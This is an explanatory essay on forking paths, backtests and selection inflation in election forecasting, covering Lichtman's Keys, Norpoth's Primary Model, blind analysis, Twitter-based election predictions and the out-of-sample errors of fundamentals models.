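In September 2016, Nate Cohn of the New York Times ran an exercise that shows how far reasonable choices can move an estimate. He sent the raw data from a poll of 867 people in Florida to four outside groups and asked each to estimate Hillary Clinton's lead over Donald Trump. *Trump +1 in Florida* (Gelman, 2016) lists their answers alongside that of the Times's own pollster. Gelman belonged to the group that put Trump ahead.

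| Analysts | Estimate for Florida |
|---|---|
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | Clinton +4 |
| Franklin | Clinton +3 |
| Ruffini | Clinton +1 |
| New York Times and Siena College | Clinton +1 |
| Corbett-Davies, Rothschild and Gelman | Trump +1 |

The differences came from decisions such as whom to count as a likely voter and how to weight the sample. Chance in who answered the phone can't explain them, because the respondents were the same. Gelman's group adjusted for party registration, and the sample contained more registered Democrats than they expected in the electorate.

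Gelman thought the spread was smaller than it looked. A five-point range amounts to a standard deviation of about 2 points in the lead, or 1 point in each candidate's share. Sampling alone gives a poll of this size a standard error of roughly 3 points in the lead. So the analysts' choices added a good deal of uncertainty, though less than sampling did.

Trump won Florida by 1.2 points, and Gelman's group was closest. That doesn't prove its method was best, because the sample could easily have been off by more than the gap between the groups' estimates. All five groups gave their answers before the vote, so the exercise measures how much freedom analysts had in their choices, not how they use it when they know the result. An analyst working with the same file in December 2016 could easily have seen adjusting for party registration as obviously correct, and could have defended the decision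 on good technical grounds.

### Near-perfect or mediocre, from the same data

The choice of what to predict can matter even more. Hofman and colleagues describe an earlier study, with the same lead author, of how many times other users will repost a social media post. The dataset and the model specification stayed fixed. When the task was to say whether a post would get at least ten reposts, accuracy was close to 100%. When the task was to predict the number of reposts, the model's R-squared was about 35%. (R-squared is the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for.)

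Both figures are correct. The first is high because very few posts reach ten reposts. If one post in a hundred does, a rule that predicts that no post will is right 99% of the time without using any information about what makes posts spread. A researcher who tried both versions, even while still developing the model, might publish the first as a success and discard the second.

Election modellers also have to choose how to score their predictions. Where seats or states rarely change hands, a model scores much better on how many winners it predicts correctly than on how well it predicts the change in each party's vote. Choosing to count winners is debatable even when the modeller decides before seeing either score. Deciding afterwards also selects for a good score, and readers may not be able to tell from the published paper when the choice was made.

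### Allan Lichtman's Keys to the White House

The historian Allan Lichtman became famous for the Keys to the White House, a forecasting system whose record depends heavily on what it is supposed to predict. He and the seismologist Vladimir Keilis-Borok developed it from the American elections of 1860 to 1980. The system uses 13 true-or-false statements about matters such as recession, scandal and success abroad. If six or more are false, it predicts that the party holding the White House will lose.

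Those first 31 elections are a backtest, and hindsight could affect the answers to the keys as well as the rule. Two of the keys depend on whether each candidate is charismatic or a national hero, which is hard to judge for a candidate already known to have won. The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman is Famous for Correctly Predicting the 2016 Election* (2024) reports that the forecaster Nate Silver raised this objection in 2011.

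Since 1984, Lichtman has published his forecasts before each vote. Some were impressive. In 1988, for example, he predicted that George H. W. Bush would win when Michael Dukakis was well ahead in the polls. The dispute is about whether the Keys predict who wins the popular vote or who becomes president. Al Gore in 2000 and Hillary Clinton in 2016 both won the popular vote but lost the presidency. Lichtman forecast wins for Gore in 2000 and Trump in 2016, and has claimed both forecasts as successes.

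His own statements, most of them collected by The Postrider, run as follows:

| Date | Where | What Lichtman said the Keys predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 and 1996 | Books | The popular vote |
| 2000 | Forecast article | Democrats will keep the White House; no mention of the popular vote |
| 2004 to 2012 | Forecast articles | The popular vote |
| May 2016 | Book | Only the national popular vote |
| 21 September 2016 | Washington Post interview | Trump will win, without saying which count |
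| October 2016 | Forecast article | The popular vote, and not the Electoral College tally |
| 9 November 2016 | NPR interview, the day after the vote | The popular vote was "essentially a tie"; no mention of a change |
| October 2020 | Harvard Data Science Review | The Electoral College winner, after a switch made in 2016 |

On this evidence, the definition of a correct forecast didn't change in 2000. The forecast was loosely worded, but two earlier books had tied the Keys to the popular vote, so counting Gore's popular-vote win as a success followed a rule already in print. Lichtman also argues that Florida wrongly rejected enough ballots to cost Gore the state, a case he put to the US Commission on Civil Rights in 2001.

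The prediction target did change in 2016, and The Postrider found no announcement of the change from before the election. In an article for History News Network during the campaign, Lichtman predicted that Trump "will win the presidency" but also said that the Keys predict the national popular vote, adding that the popular-vote winner had lost the presidency only once in 125 years. Lichtman seems to have treated the two outcomes as practically the same, which could explain the confusion. PBS read his prediction the same way, reporting after the vote that he had predicted Trump would win both.

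In iMediaEthics' *Did Professor Allan Lichtman correctly “predict” the winner of the 2016 presidential* (2020), David Moore argued that a forecaster can't reinterpret a model after the result and still call it a prediction. Lichtman replied that he had changed only the interpretation, not the model, and had never said that Trump would win the popular vote. He said he made the change because Democrats now get millions of surplus votes in New York and California, so they will win the popular vote in any close election. Moore's earliest evidence of this explanation was an interview on 18 November 2016, which Lichtman said was the first time anyone had asked. Lichtman conceded that he should have made his reasoning clearer before the election.

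In 2024 Lichtman added that he had finished the October 2016 article before the September interview and had reused passages from earlier years. The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman Says He Changed What the 13 Keys Predicted for 2016* (2024) checked this with the journal. An editor said that Lichtman had submitted the article on 22 September, the day after the interview, and made final edits on 3 October. Lichtman responded that he had completed the article before submitting it and that any later edits were not substantive. The editor then deferred to Lichtman's recollection.

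Whatever Lichtman had in mind in September 2016, readers had no way to know that the target had changed, and he had published text indicating that it hadn't. The Keys missed 2016 and 2024 if they predict the popular vote, or 2000 and 2024 if they predict the presidency. Either way, they were right in nine of the eleven elections from 1984 to 2024. Getting to ten requires using the popular vote for 2000 and the presidency for 2016.

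The new target also weakens the backtest. INFORMS (2020), the professional society for operations research, noted that Lichtman had developed and validated the Keys on the popular vote. The Keys indicated the popular-vote winners in 1876 and 1888, who both lost the presidency. Lichtman calls the 1876 election stolen and 1888 an anomaly.

A second choice affected the 2016 call. Lichtman had exactly six keys against the Democrats, and he counted one of them on the assumption that the Libertarian, Gary Johnson, would get at least 5% of the vote. Before the election, American University's *Presidential Predictions* reported his warning that a lower share could tilt the Keys towards the Democrats. Johnson fell short, which left five keys against them and pointed to a Clinton win. According to The Postrider, the sixth then came from Bernie Sanders's challenge for the Democratic nomination, a key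 Lichtman had left undetermined in his final forecast.

The 2024 forecast was easier to score. Lichtman picked Kamala Harris in September and still stood by that prediction the day before the vote, as Fortune (2024) reported. Trump won both the popular vote and the presidency. In FOX 29's *Allan Lichtman made the wrong presidential prediction in 2024* (2024), Lichtman blamed misinformation and said the Keys depend on "a rational, pragmatic electorate". He may be right about 2024, but the same condition would excuse any miss unless someone can tell before an election whether the electorate is rational enough.

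### Helmut Norpoth's Primary Model

Helmut Norpoth, a political scientist at Stony Brook University, predicts presidential elections mainly from how well the candidates do in the early primaries. During the 2020 campaign, news reports credited his Primary Model with correct results in 25 of the 27 elections since 1912, when presidential primaries began. The exceptions were 1960 and 2000.

Norpoth has issued forecasts from the model only since 1996, so he already knew most of those 27 results when he built it.

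| Elections | Kind of test | Correct winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1912–1992 | Backtest | 20 of 21 |
| 1996–2016 | Forecasts issued before the vote | 5 of 6 |
| 2020 | Forecast issued before the vote | 0 of 1 |

The 2020 forecast gave Trump a 91% chance of winning. He lost, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.83, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The model got five of its seven advance forecasts right. If it were as accurate as it was in its backtest, it would do that badly only about 4% of the time. This is a reason to doubt the backtest, though seven elections are too few to be sure.

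Norpoth also changed what he predicted. His equation used to predict shares of the popular vote, and in 2016 it had Trump ahead. In August 2020 a Stony Brook press release, which Lichtman quoted in his reply to Moore, announced that Norpoth would now "predict straight to the Electoral College" because of the mismatch in 2016. The announcement came three months before the vote, so there was no argument about how to score the result. Scoring the earlier forecasts by the popular vote instead of the Electoral College gives the same total, because 2000 becomes a success and 2016 a miss. But the seven forecasts don't all test the same model, because Norpoth added the South Carolina primary after 2008.

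### Hiding the result from the analyst

Some sciences deal with this problem through blind analysis, which keeps analysts from seeing the answer until they have made their choices. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early example, in which the physicist Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The calculation depended on a certain angle in the apparatus, and Dunnington didn't measure that angle accurately until he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish.

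The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of the method in a 2015 essay in Nature. As MacCoun explained to Stanford News (2015), a computer can add random noise to the data, shift all the values or scramble the labels. The researchers then make their decisions without knowing which ones help their hypothesis. They may do more analysis after seeing the true results, but they have to report it as "post-blind" and therefore less credible.

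For an election model, the kind of disguise matters. Suppose a colleague secretly adds 3.7 points to every result in the invented country. The fitted rule changes from 47 + 2 × growth to 50.7 + 2 × growth, and the modeller can no longer tell who won. But every miss is the same size as before, so the modeller can still see which elections would be convenient to drop. To hide the misses, the colleague has to add a different random number to each result. The modeller can then test the code, fill in missing data and decide which elections to exclude, without knowing whether these choices improve the score. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that blinding needs at least two people, one to disguise the data and one to analyse them.

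Blinding has limits even when the result stays hidden. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023), a sceptical review, quotes a warning that a blind analysis isn't necessarily correct, and that nobody should publish one they know to be wrong just because it was blind. It then describes a case where researchers appear to have done that. A modeller who finds a typing error after the results are revealed should fix it and report the scores from before and after the fix.

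The bigger difficulty with elections is that everyone remembers who won. Removing the dates doesn't help much, because an American political scientist who sees a shrinking economy, a very unpopular president and a party finishing its second term will recognise 2008. Cosmologists have a milder version of this problem, because they know what earlier experiments found. *Blinding multi-probe cosmological experiments* (2019) says they must either accept those findings as true and build them into the analysis, or use them as a check and guard against being biased towards them. A backtest always uses the known results as the check. Disguising the data also can't remove the influence of those results on the choice of predictors, since modellers got the idea of using economic growth or primary results from watching past elections.

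Blinding is more practical for elections the analyst doesn't know, such as local contests in another country. Hofman and colleagues describe a related arrangement, in which an organiser publishes data for building models, keeps the test results secret and scores teams' predictions. An organiser could do this with thousands of council seats, but not with the last sixteen presidential elections.

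## Election predictions from Twitter that were made after the vote

In 2010, researchers in Munich reported that counting tweets would have predicted the previous year's German election almost as well as the polls. Researchers elsewhere soon tried the same method on other elections, nearly always after the vote. The German study is an unusually clear example of how an analyst's choices affect a backtest, because a second group had collected tweets about the same campaign and could change those choices one at a time.

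### Counting tweets in Germany

For *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) collected 104,003 tweets from 13 August to 19 September 2009, ahead of the German federal election on 27 September. They searched for the names of the six parties in parliament and some of their leading politicians. They took each party's share of all party mentions as its predicted share of the vote, whether people were praising the party or complaining about it.

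The rule put the six parties in the right order. Its mean absolute error was 1.65 points, and its largest error was 3.3 points, for the Greens. Tumasjan and colleagues' *Election Forecasts with Twitter* (2010), a longer version of the study, compares this with the last polls from six research institutes, whose errors ranged from 1.1 to 1.7 points. The tweet count was about as accurate as the worst of the six pollsters and cost almost nothing.

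The result is surprising because about 4% of the users wrote more than 40% of the messages, and accounts carrying a party's name devoted roughly 80% of their party mentions to that party. Tumasjan and colleagues argued that Twitter works somewhat like a financial market, in that users pass on the information they find valuable, so their individual biases can cancel out. They strongly believed that their result was not due to chance, but one election with six parties is too little evidence to tell.

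### The Pirate Party

Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the count with tweets they had collected themselves. They found 178,825 party mentions over the same dates, compared with 102,666 in the original paper, and could not explain the difference because that paper gave few details of how its tweets were collected. But the parties' shares of mentions were similar, and the error for the same six parties was 1.51 points, slightly lower than in the original.

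They then added a seventh party. The Pirate Party was new and had a large following online.

| Party | Mentions, six parties (%) | Vote, six parties (%) | Mentions, seven parties (%) | Vote, seven parties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats (CDU) | 30.1 | 29.0 | 18.6 | 28.4 |
| Social Democrats | 26.6 | 24.5 | 14.7 | 24.0 |
| Free Democrats | 17.3 | 15.5 | 11.2 | 15.2 |
| The Left | 12.4 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
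| Greens | 8.0 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| Christian Social Union (CSU) | 5.6 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Pirate Party | not counted | not counted | 34.8 | 2.1 |

(The six-party mentions are from the original study and the seven-party mentions from the repeat.)

Including the Pirate Party raised the error from 1.51 points to more than 9. Anyone using the rule would have expected the party to lead the next government.

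One reason to leave the Pirates out is that nobody expected them to enter parliament. Jungherr and colleagues replied that this expectation came largely from opinion polls, so a method that relies on it to decide which parties to count is not independent of polls. A forecaster could choose the parties before any election without using polls by counting only those already in parliament, as the original study did. But this rule works badly when the party system changes. In 2017 it would have left out both the Free Democrats and the Alternative for Germany, which together won 23% of the vote.

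The dates mattered too. Jungherr and colleagues went back to the six parties and tried seven periods.

| Tweets counted | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|
| 13 August to 27 September (election day) | 2.13 |
| 13 August to 19 September (the original dates) | 1.51 |
| 20 August to 19 September | 1.62 |
| 27 August to 19 September | 1.82 |
| 3 to 19 September | 1.90 |
| 10 to 19 September | 2.17 |
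| 17 to 19 September | 3.34 |

The original dates gave the lowest error of the seven date ranges. They ran from a Thursday to a Saturday, and neither day had any obvious significance in the campaign. Counting tweets up to election day, which is probably what most people would do, gave a larger error than any of the six pollsters had.

The 46 days from 13 August to 27 September contain 1,081 unbroken periods that an analyst could choose. Most of them overlap heavily, but someone who knew the result could still easily find one that made the prediction look good. Nothing suggests that the Munich researchers searched for one, and they may have had a practical reason for stopping when they did. But the "forking paths" problem arises even when an analyst tries only one period. The researchers also gave no reason for their dates, so nobody could tell which dates to use for the next election.

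The Munich researchers replied in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (2011) that the data and analyses supported their conclusions well. The computer scientist Daniel Gayo-Avello was unconvinced. In *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (2012), he wrote that they had toned down their claims by saying that Twitter should complement polls rather than replace them and that the prediction was not their main finding. The first criticism is a little unfair, because they had already written in their 2010 paper that Twitter may complement polls. The second is fairer, because that paper's title began with "Predicting Elections with Twitter".

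### A literature without forecasts

Gayo-Avello reviewed the research on Twitter and elections and reported, "I have not found a single paper predicting a future result." The papers claimed only that someone could have made a prediction. Few papers reported failures, which suggests that many researchers tried the idea, got a bad result and didn't publish it. Gayo-Avello advised anyone who claims to have a method to use it on an election that hasn't happened yet, since there are elections virtually all the time.

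A second paper, *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (2012), compared the studies' methods. They differed at nearly every step:

- **Dates.** Some researchers began collecting tweets three years before the election and others a week before. All of them continued until the eve of the vote or election day, except the Munich group.
- **What counts as a vote.** Some counted every tweet that named a party. Others used lists of positive and negative words to sort the tweets first. Most added up tweets for the whole country, but one study assigned a vote to each user.
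- **Whose tweets count.** Only two studies restricted the data to users in the right place, and none removed spam or propaganda.
- **What counts as success.** Researchers variously compared their figures with vote shares, seats, winners or opinion polls.

A researcher could defend almost any combination of these choices. Five starting dates, two ways of counting and three measures of success make 30 versions of the same study, and the choice of which parties to include adds more.

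Gayo-Avello compared the studies with the same baseline, which assumes that each party or candidate's side will repeat its result from the previous election.

| Election | Repeat the last result | Tweet counts | Sentiment analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 (selected states) | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
| Germany, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | – |
| US Senate, 2010 (six races) | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
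| Ireland, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Singapore, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | – |
| Dutch Senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

(All figures are mean absolute errors in percentage points.)

Tweet counts beat the baseline in three of the six cases. Gayo-Avello thought the successes could be due to chance, or to researchers unintentionally dredging the data for a good result. Sentiment analysis beat the baseline in three of four cases. But the Irish model had been trained on polls for the election it was predicting, and the Dutch model used polls to correct its figures.

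The German result is stronger than this verdict suggests. Even in the worst of the seven periods, the error was 3.34 points, compared with 3.75 for the baseline, so the tweets did contain some information about support for the six established parties. But German forecasters also had polls, which were more accurate and didn't require a decision about whether to include the Pirate Party.

In the published version, *A Meta-Analysis of State-of-the-Art Electoral Prediction From Twitter Data* (2013), Gayo-Avello added a study of two French elections in 2012. The study's predictions had errors of 3.26 and 2.38 points, somewhat larger than the polls' errors. He now saw some reasons for optimism, but every study in the review had still been written after the vote.

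### Half the races right

Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello, in *How (Not) To Predict Elections* (2011), tried the published methods on six closely fought US Senate races from 2010. One method counted the tweets that named each candidate. The other used lists of positive and negative words, and credited a candidate with positive tweets about themselves and negative tweets about their opponent:

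share for A = (positive about A + negative about B) / (all positive and negative tweets about either)

| State | Democrat's share of the two-party vote (%) | By tweet count (%) | By sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 47.6 | 53.9 | 46.5 |
| Colorado | 50.9 | 26.3 | 63.3 |
| Nevada | 53.1 | 51.2 | 48.4 |
| California | 54.1 | 57.9 | 47.8 |
| Kentucky | 44.3 | 4.7 | 43.1 |
| Delaware | 58.6 | 32.1 | 38.8 |

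Each method picked the winner in three of six races, which is what coin flips would average. The table also shows that a method's apparent accuracy depends on the measure of success. The tweet count predicted the right winner in Kentucky with an error of almost 40 points, while the sentiment method predicted the wrong winner in California with an error of only about 6.

In Massachusetts, the Republican, Scott Brown, had 53.3% of the mentions in all the tweets the researchers collected, very close to his 52.4% of the two-party vote. But their collection ran until the day after the election. Before election day Brown had only 46.1% of the mentions, which would have predicted his defeat. In the ten hours after the vote he had 70.3%, because people were tweeting about his win. This is an example of leakage, which occurs when a test includes information that a forecaster could not have had before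 the vote. The total alone would have looked like one of the best predictions in the literature, but the researchers spotted the leakage because they checked the tweets by date.

The sentiment method looked better on Massachusetts, with an error of about a point, so the researchers checked how accurately the software classified tweets. They labelled 2,259 tweets by hand, and the software's labels matched theirs 36.9% of the time. Random guessing among the three categories would match about a third of the time. Of 925 tweets from a smear campaign against the Democrat, Martha Coakley, the software classified 344 as negative and 369 as positive.

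Metaxas and colleagues argued that beating a coin flip is too low a standard. The person already in office usually wins US congressional elections, so they proposed "the incumbent wins" as the baseline. Incumbents won 91.6% of the races they entered in 2008, and 84.5% even in 2010, a bad year for them. Those rates are a harsh standard for six races chosen because they were close. Only three of the six had an incumbent running, and all three incumbents won. Counting tweets correctly predicted two of those results, and the sentiment method one.

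They also described an earlier test in which two of them used Google searches instead of tweets. The two divided congressional races into groups by how strongly the candidates contested them, and found a group in which search volume had correctly predicted 81% of the winners in 2008. In 2010 it correctly predicted 34% in the same group.

In 2013, sociologists at Indiana University said they had shown that tweets predict elections. They had taken tweets naming the candidates in each House race during the three months before the 2010 election, and used the Republican's share of them to predict the result (Nagler 2013, *No, You Can't Predict US Congressional Election Outcomes with Tweet Shares*). Roll Call's *Twitter Can't Yet Predict Elections* (2013) also raised the incumbency baseline, pointing out that House re-election rates had exceeded 90% in 19 of the previous 23 elections, so most races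 can be called without tweets.

The sociologists controlled for incumbency and still found a relationship between tweet share and the vote, but it was small. A difference of one standard deviation in the tweet-share margin corresponded to about 5,000 votes, which *Some analysis of tweet shares and "predicting" election outcomes* (2013) put at roughly a tenth of the importance of incumbency. A statistically significant relationship of that size may interest sociologists but be of little use for forecasting.

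### Obama wins Texas

Gayo-Avello had begun with a failed prediction of his own. He collected tweets about the 2008 presidential candidates from June until the day before the vote, worked out where the users lived, and estimated the result in each of several states. His methods correctly indicated that Barack Obama would win the election, but they also indicated that he would win every state in the study, including Texas, which John McCain won by 12 points. Someone who reported only the national winner could have published this as a successful prediction.

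Gayo-Avello described the failure in a 2011 paper, *Don't turn social media into another "Literary Digest" poll*. The Literary Digest was an American magazine whose 1936 poll collected over two million replies and wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose. Despite its size, the sample was unrepresentative, as was the Twitter sample. Gayo-Avello found the ages of about 2,500 Twitter users in public records, and most were between 18 and 44. Weighting the age groups by their turnout in 2004 reduced the error from 13.1 points to 11.6, which was still about twice the error from assuming the previous election's result would repeat.

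He could also check the software against some real votes, because a website had asked people to tweet whom they had voted for. The software was correct for 88.8% of the people it labelled Obama voters, but for only 17.7% of those it labelled McCain voters. Its mistakes about the two candidates were clearly not similar, so they would not cancel out over many tweets. Researchers who used such software had argued that they would.

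### From one House election to the next

All of these tests looked back at an election that was already over. The political scientist Mark Huberty instead trained an algorithm on the wording of tweets about candidates in the 2010 US House election, then applied it to the 2012 election. On 2010 races that he had kept out of the training data, the algorithm did better than the rule that the incumbent wins, but it lost that advantage in 2012. Simpler methods based on tweet counts and sentiment failed in the same way, despite promising backtests.

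Unlike many researchers, Huberty had tested his model on races it had not seen. But those races took place on the same day as the training races, in a year when Republicans gained 63 seats and their supporters were unusually active. A model could learn patterns in tweets that were specific to that Republican wave and still do well on other 2010 races. He needed another election to test whether the model worked beyond 2010. In *Can We Vote with Our Tweet?* (2015), Huberty concluded that every known social media method had failed when used to forecast a coming election. He blamed the data more than the algorithms, because the people who tweet about politics are not a stable or representative sample of voters.

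### The British election of 2015

Burnap, Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *140 Characters to Victory?*, took up Gayo-Avello's challenge to predict an election in advance. They calculated their forecast for the British general election on 9 March 2015, about two months before the vote on 7 May, and their paper is dated 6 May. It worked as follows:

1. They collected 13.9 million tweets that named a party or its leader, and dropped those that contained more than one of their search terms.
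2. Software scored each tweet from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). They discarded tweets below −1, treated the rest as voting intentions and added up the scores for each party.
3. They corrected for irrelevant tweets. Only 19.4% of the tweets containing "Greens", for example, were about the British party, and many of the others were about the Australian one.
4. Each party's share of the total became its predicted share of the vote. They then added its change since 2010 to its previous share in every constituency, and gave the seat to whoever came top.

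In Halesowen and Rowley Regis, for instance, the Conservatives led Labour by 41.2% to 36.6% in 2010. The forecast changes put Labour ahead by 35.9% to 34.4%, but the Conservatives kept the seat.

| Party | Twitter forecast (seats) | Result in 2015 | Result in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 285 | 330 | 306 |
| Labour | 306 | 232 | 258 |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 56 | 6 |
| Liberal Democrat | 21 | 8 | 57 |
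| UKIP | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Plaid Cymru | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Green | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forecast was a parliament with no majority and Labour as the largest party, but the Conservatives won outright. Most forecasters who used polls also expected no majority, so missing the majority is only weak evidence against Twitter. The seat totals are stronger evidence. Across these seven parties, the forecast was wrong by a total of 183 seats, whereas repeating the 2010 result would have been wrong by 150.

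The forecast did slightly better on vote shares than the baseline of repeating the 2010 results. Its average error for the six largest parties in the forecast was about 5.1 points, compared with 5.4 for the baseline. The largest error was for UKIP, an anti-EU party with many vocal supporters online. The forecast gave it 23.8% of the vote, but it won 12.6%.

Burnap and colleagues could see before the vote that their seat forecast for the Scottish National Party was much too low, but they published it anyway. They explained that only about 1% of tweets came with a precise location, so they had to assume that each party's supporters were spread evenly across the country. The party stands only in Scotland, and it would have needed nearly every vote there to reach its forecast share of 9.2% of the British vote. Because the model spread those votes evenly, it forecast only nine seats. The party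 won 56 of Scotland's 59 seats with 4.7% of the national vote.

After the election, an analyst could have found sensible reasons to leave out UKIP and the Scottish National Party. UKIP's supporters tweeted far more than their numbers justified, and predicting the Scottish party's share required tweets with locations. Leaving out both parties and rescaling the other four parties' shares to 100% reduces the average error from about 5 points to 2.7. The Munich study had left out the Pirate Party in much the same way. But Burnap and colleagues had included all the parties in a forecast dated before the vote, so their error stayed at about 5 points.

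## Presidential models: fit to the past and error on the next election

Researchers who counted tweets seldom forecast an election before it happened, but political scientists have used fundamentals models to do so for decades. Mongrain and Stegmaier (2024) recount in *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections* that journals have run special issues of these forecasts since 1994. We can therefore compare how well these models fit past elections with how far they missed the next one.

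### Nate Silver's review

In March 2012 the forecaster Nate Silver published a comparison of forecasts and results for the five presidential elections from 1992 to 2008 on his site, FiveThirtyEight. He tried to find every forecast that met a set definition, according to Angry Bear's *Silver vs Academic Election Forecasters*. In a passage that The American Prospect quoted, he concluded that fundamentals models had "almost no predictive power at all", even though some were said to explain as much as 90% of voting results. The forecasts accounted for about 4% of the variation in the vote for the president's party (R-squared 0.0371).

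The 90% measures fit to elections whose results the modellers already knew, while the 4% compares forecasts with results that came later.

Silver's harshest criticism was of models that relied mainly on economic data and used no polls. Brookings' *What do the models say about who will win in November* likewise reports that models that include a measure of public opinion, such as the president's approval rating, have had better records on average.

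The political scientist Jonathan Bernstein thought Silver had overstated his case. In *Fun With Forecast Models* (Plain Blog About Politics, 2012), he took the three strongest forecasting systems in Silver's collection (Abramowitz's, Hibbs's, and Wlezien and Erikson's) and averaged their available forecasts for each election.

| Election | Average forecast for the president's party (%) | Result (%) | Miss (points) |
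|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 1.0 |
| 1996 | 55.4 | 54.7 | 0.7 |
| 2000 | 54.4 | 50.3 | 4.1 |
| 2004 | 52.9 | 51.2 | 1.7 |
| 2008 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 1.0 |

The average of the three strong models Bernstein picked has a mean absolute error of 1.7 points, against 2.7 for guessing a tie every time. Its R-squared is 87%, compared with 4% for Silver's whole group of fundamentals models over the same five elections. Part of the difference comes from averaging and part from selection inflation, because Bernstein chose the models knowing which had done well. He reminded readers that he had picked them, but thought there was a good argument that this was more than cherry-picking.

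Matthew Dickinson, a political scientist at Middlebury College, objected to judging all the models together. He argued that some had performed quite well and that political scientists build them mainly to test explanations of how people vote, so a miss can be useful if it exposes a wrong assumption. Silver answered that some people beat the casino at roulette on any given evening. He thought some models were better built than others, but said their results on new elections were consistent with no skill and a fair amount of luck. He guessed that a well-built fundamentals model could explain about half of the variation in results. *The Gamble*, a book about the 2012 election, estimates that changes in GDP alone explain about 40%.

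Silver was right to distrust the 90%, but five elections can't establish that the models were useless. Even if a forecaster's predictions explained half of the variation over the long run, about one in eight sets of five elections would show a correlation as low as the one Silver found. Silver later gave the fundamentals more credit. In January 2017 he criticised reporters for ignoring economic conditions and other fundamentals that had pointed to a close race in 2016. Political Wire's *Nate Silver, Then and Now* (2017) compares that criticism with his 2012 verdict.

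### Seven points apart in 2000

Most of the dispute concerns the 2000 election. The economy was strong and the president was popular, and the major models forecast that Al Gore would get between 50.8% and 60.3% of the two-party vote. He got 50.3%. Critics called the forecasts a fiasco. Campbell replied that the models had forecast the popular vote, which Gore won, and that their errors varied too much for a single label. Ray Fair's model missed by 0.5 points, Campbell's own by 2.5, Abramowitz's by 2.9, and the other five by more than 4.5.

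More troubling, two models built on the same theory produced forecasts 7.1 percentage points apart. Abramowitz and Thomas Holbrook each used presidential approval, the state of the economy and the number of terms the president's party had held office, but they measured approval and the economy differently. Abramowitz's equation predicted 53.2% for Gore, and Holbrook's predicted 60.3%.

The theory of retrospective voting does not specify which measure of the economy to use. After the 2000 election, it was clear that Abramowitz's measures had worked better, so a modeller starting work in 2001 would have had good reason to copy them. A backtest of the new model would then have shown a modest error for 2000, even though the theory alone had allowed forecasts seven points apart.

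To explain the miss, Campbell pointed to Gore's unusual decision to campaign on the future instead of the administration's record. Bernstein suspected a late weakening of the economy, some of which appeared only in figures revised after the election. Larry Bartels and John Zaller combined 48 regression models and concluded that there was nothing to explain, because the result was about what it should have been. *Fundamentals models for presidential elections* (Freethought Blogs, 2012) quotes the passage. Combining models is sensible, but Bartels and Zaller published their paper in March 2001, after the election, so it shows that a large set of models could fit the result, not that anyone had forecast it by combining them.

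A model's accuracy in 2000 was also a poor guide to its accuracy in 2004. Fair's model had the smallest error in 2000, but in 2004 it was one of three that missed by more than 4.5 points.

### The same models tested forwards

In *Vintage errors*, Kayser and Leininger (2015) ran a test that can be used to measure the gap for particular models. They rebuilt several well-known equations and predicted each election from 1984 to 2012 using only the elections before it, which is stricter than leave-one-out testing. For example, they predicted the 1984 election with an equation fitted to the nine elections from 1948 to 1980.

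The table lists their results next to the fit Campbell reported in 2008 for his own model and Abramowitz's. The root-mean-square miss is the square root of the average squared miss, so it gives large misses more weight than the mean absolute error does.

| Measure | Campbell's model | Abramowitz's model |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted R-squared, 1948–2004 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Root-mean-square miss on the elections used in the fit (points) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
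| Root-mean-square miss on the next election, 1984–2012 (points) | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Mean absolute error, leaving one election out, 1948–2004 (points) | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Mean absolute error on the next election, 1984–2012 (points) | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Campbell's model fits past elections better than Abramowitz's, but it did worse on the next election. Its root-mean-square error more than doubled between the elections it was fitted to and the next one, while that of Abramowitz's model rose by about 40%.

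The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and the equations changed a little between 2008 and 2012. Short data series could also have made the early predictions worse. Kayser and Leininger checked this by giving more weight to later elections, whose predictions drew on more data, and the average error of Campbell's model stayed at 2.5 points. Even this test is a backtest. The political scientists had chosen these variables after seeing most of the results, so a prospective test could show larger errors.

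The forecasts that Campbell and Abramowitz published at the time support the same conclusion, since all four errors were larger than the corresponding leave-one-out averages. Campbell missed by 2.5 points in 2000 and Abramowitz by 2.9, and each missed by between 2.3 and 3.1 points in 2004.

### Half the credit for the economy

Campbell's 2008 article also describes a revision to his model, which had given the candidate of the president's party full credit or blame for economic growth. He suspected this was wrong when the president wasn't running, since voters might not reward Gore for Bill Clinton's economy as much as they would have rewarded Clinton. So he halved the growth figure for the five "open-seat" elections of 1952, 1960, 1968, 1988 and 2000, and refitted the equation.

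| Campbell's model, leaving one election out | Full credit | Half credit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, all 15 elections | 1.59 | 1.46 |
| President running (10 elections) | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| President not running (5 elections) | 1.76 | 1.66 |
| Largest error | 5.2 | 3.9 |

The average error fell by 0.13 points. It fell slightly more in the ten elections where the president was running, and where Campbell had left the growth figure unchanged, than in the five where he had halved it. Those ten elections accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total improvement. An improvement that comes mainly from elections the adjustment wasn't designed for is weak evidence for the reason behind it. This doesn't prove the adjustment was a mistake, because changing five data points shifts the fitted line, and a better line can reduce the error in every election.

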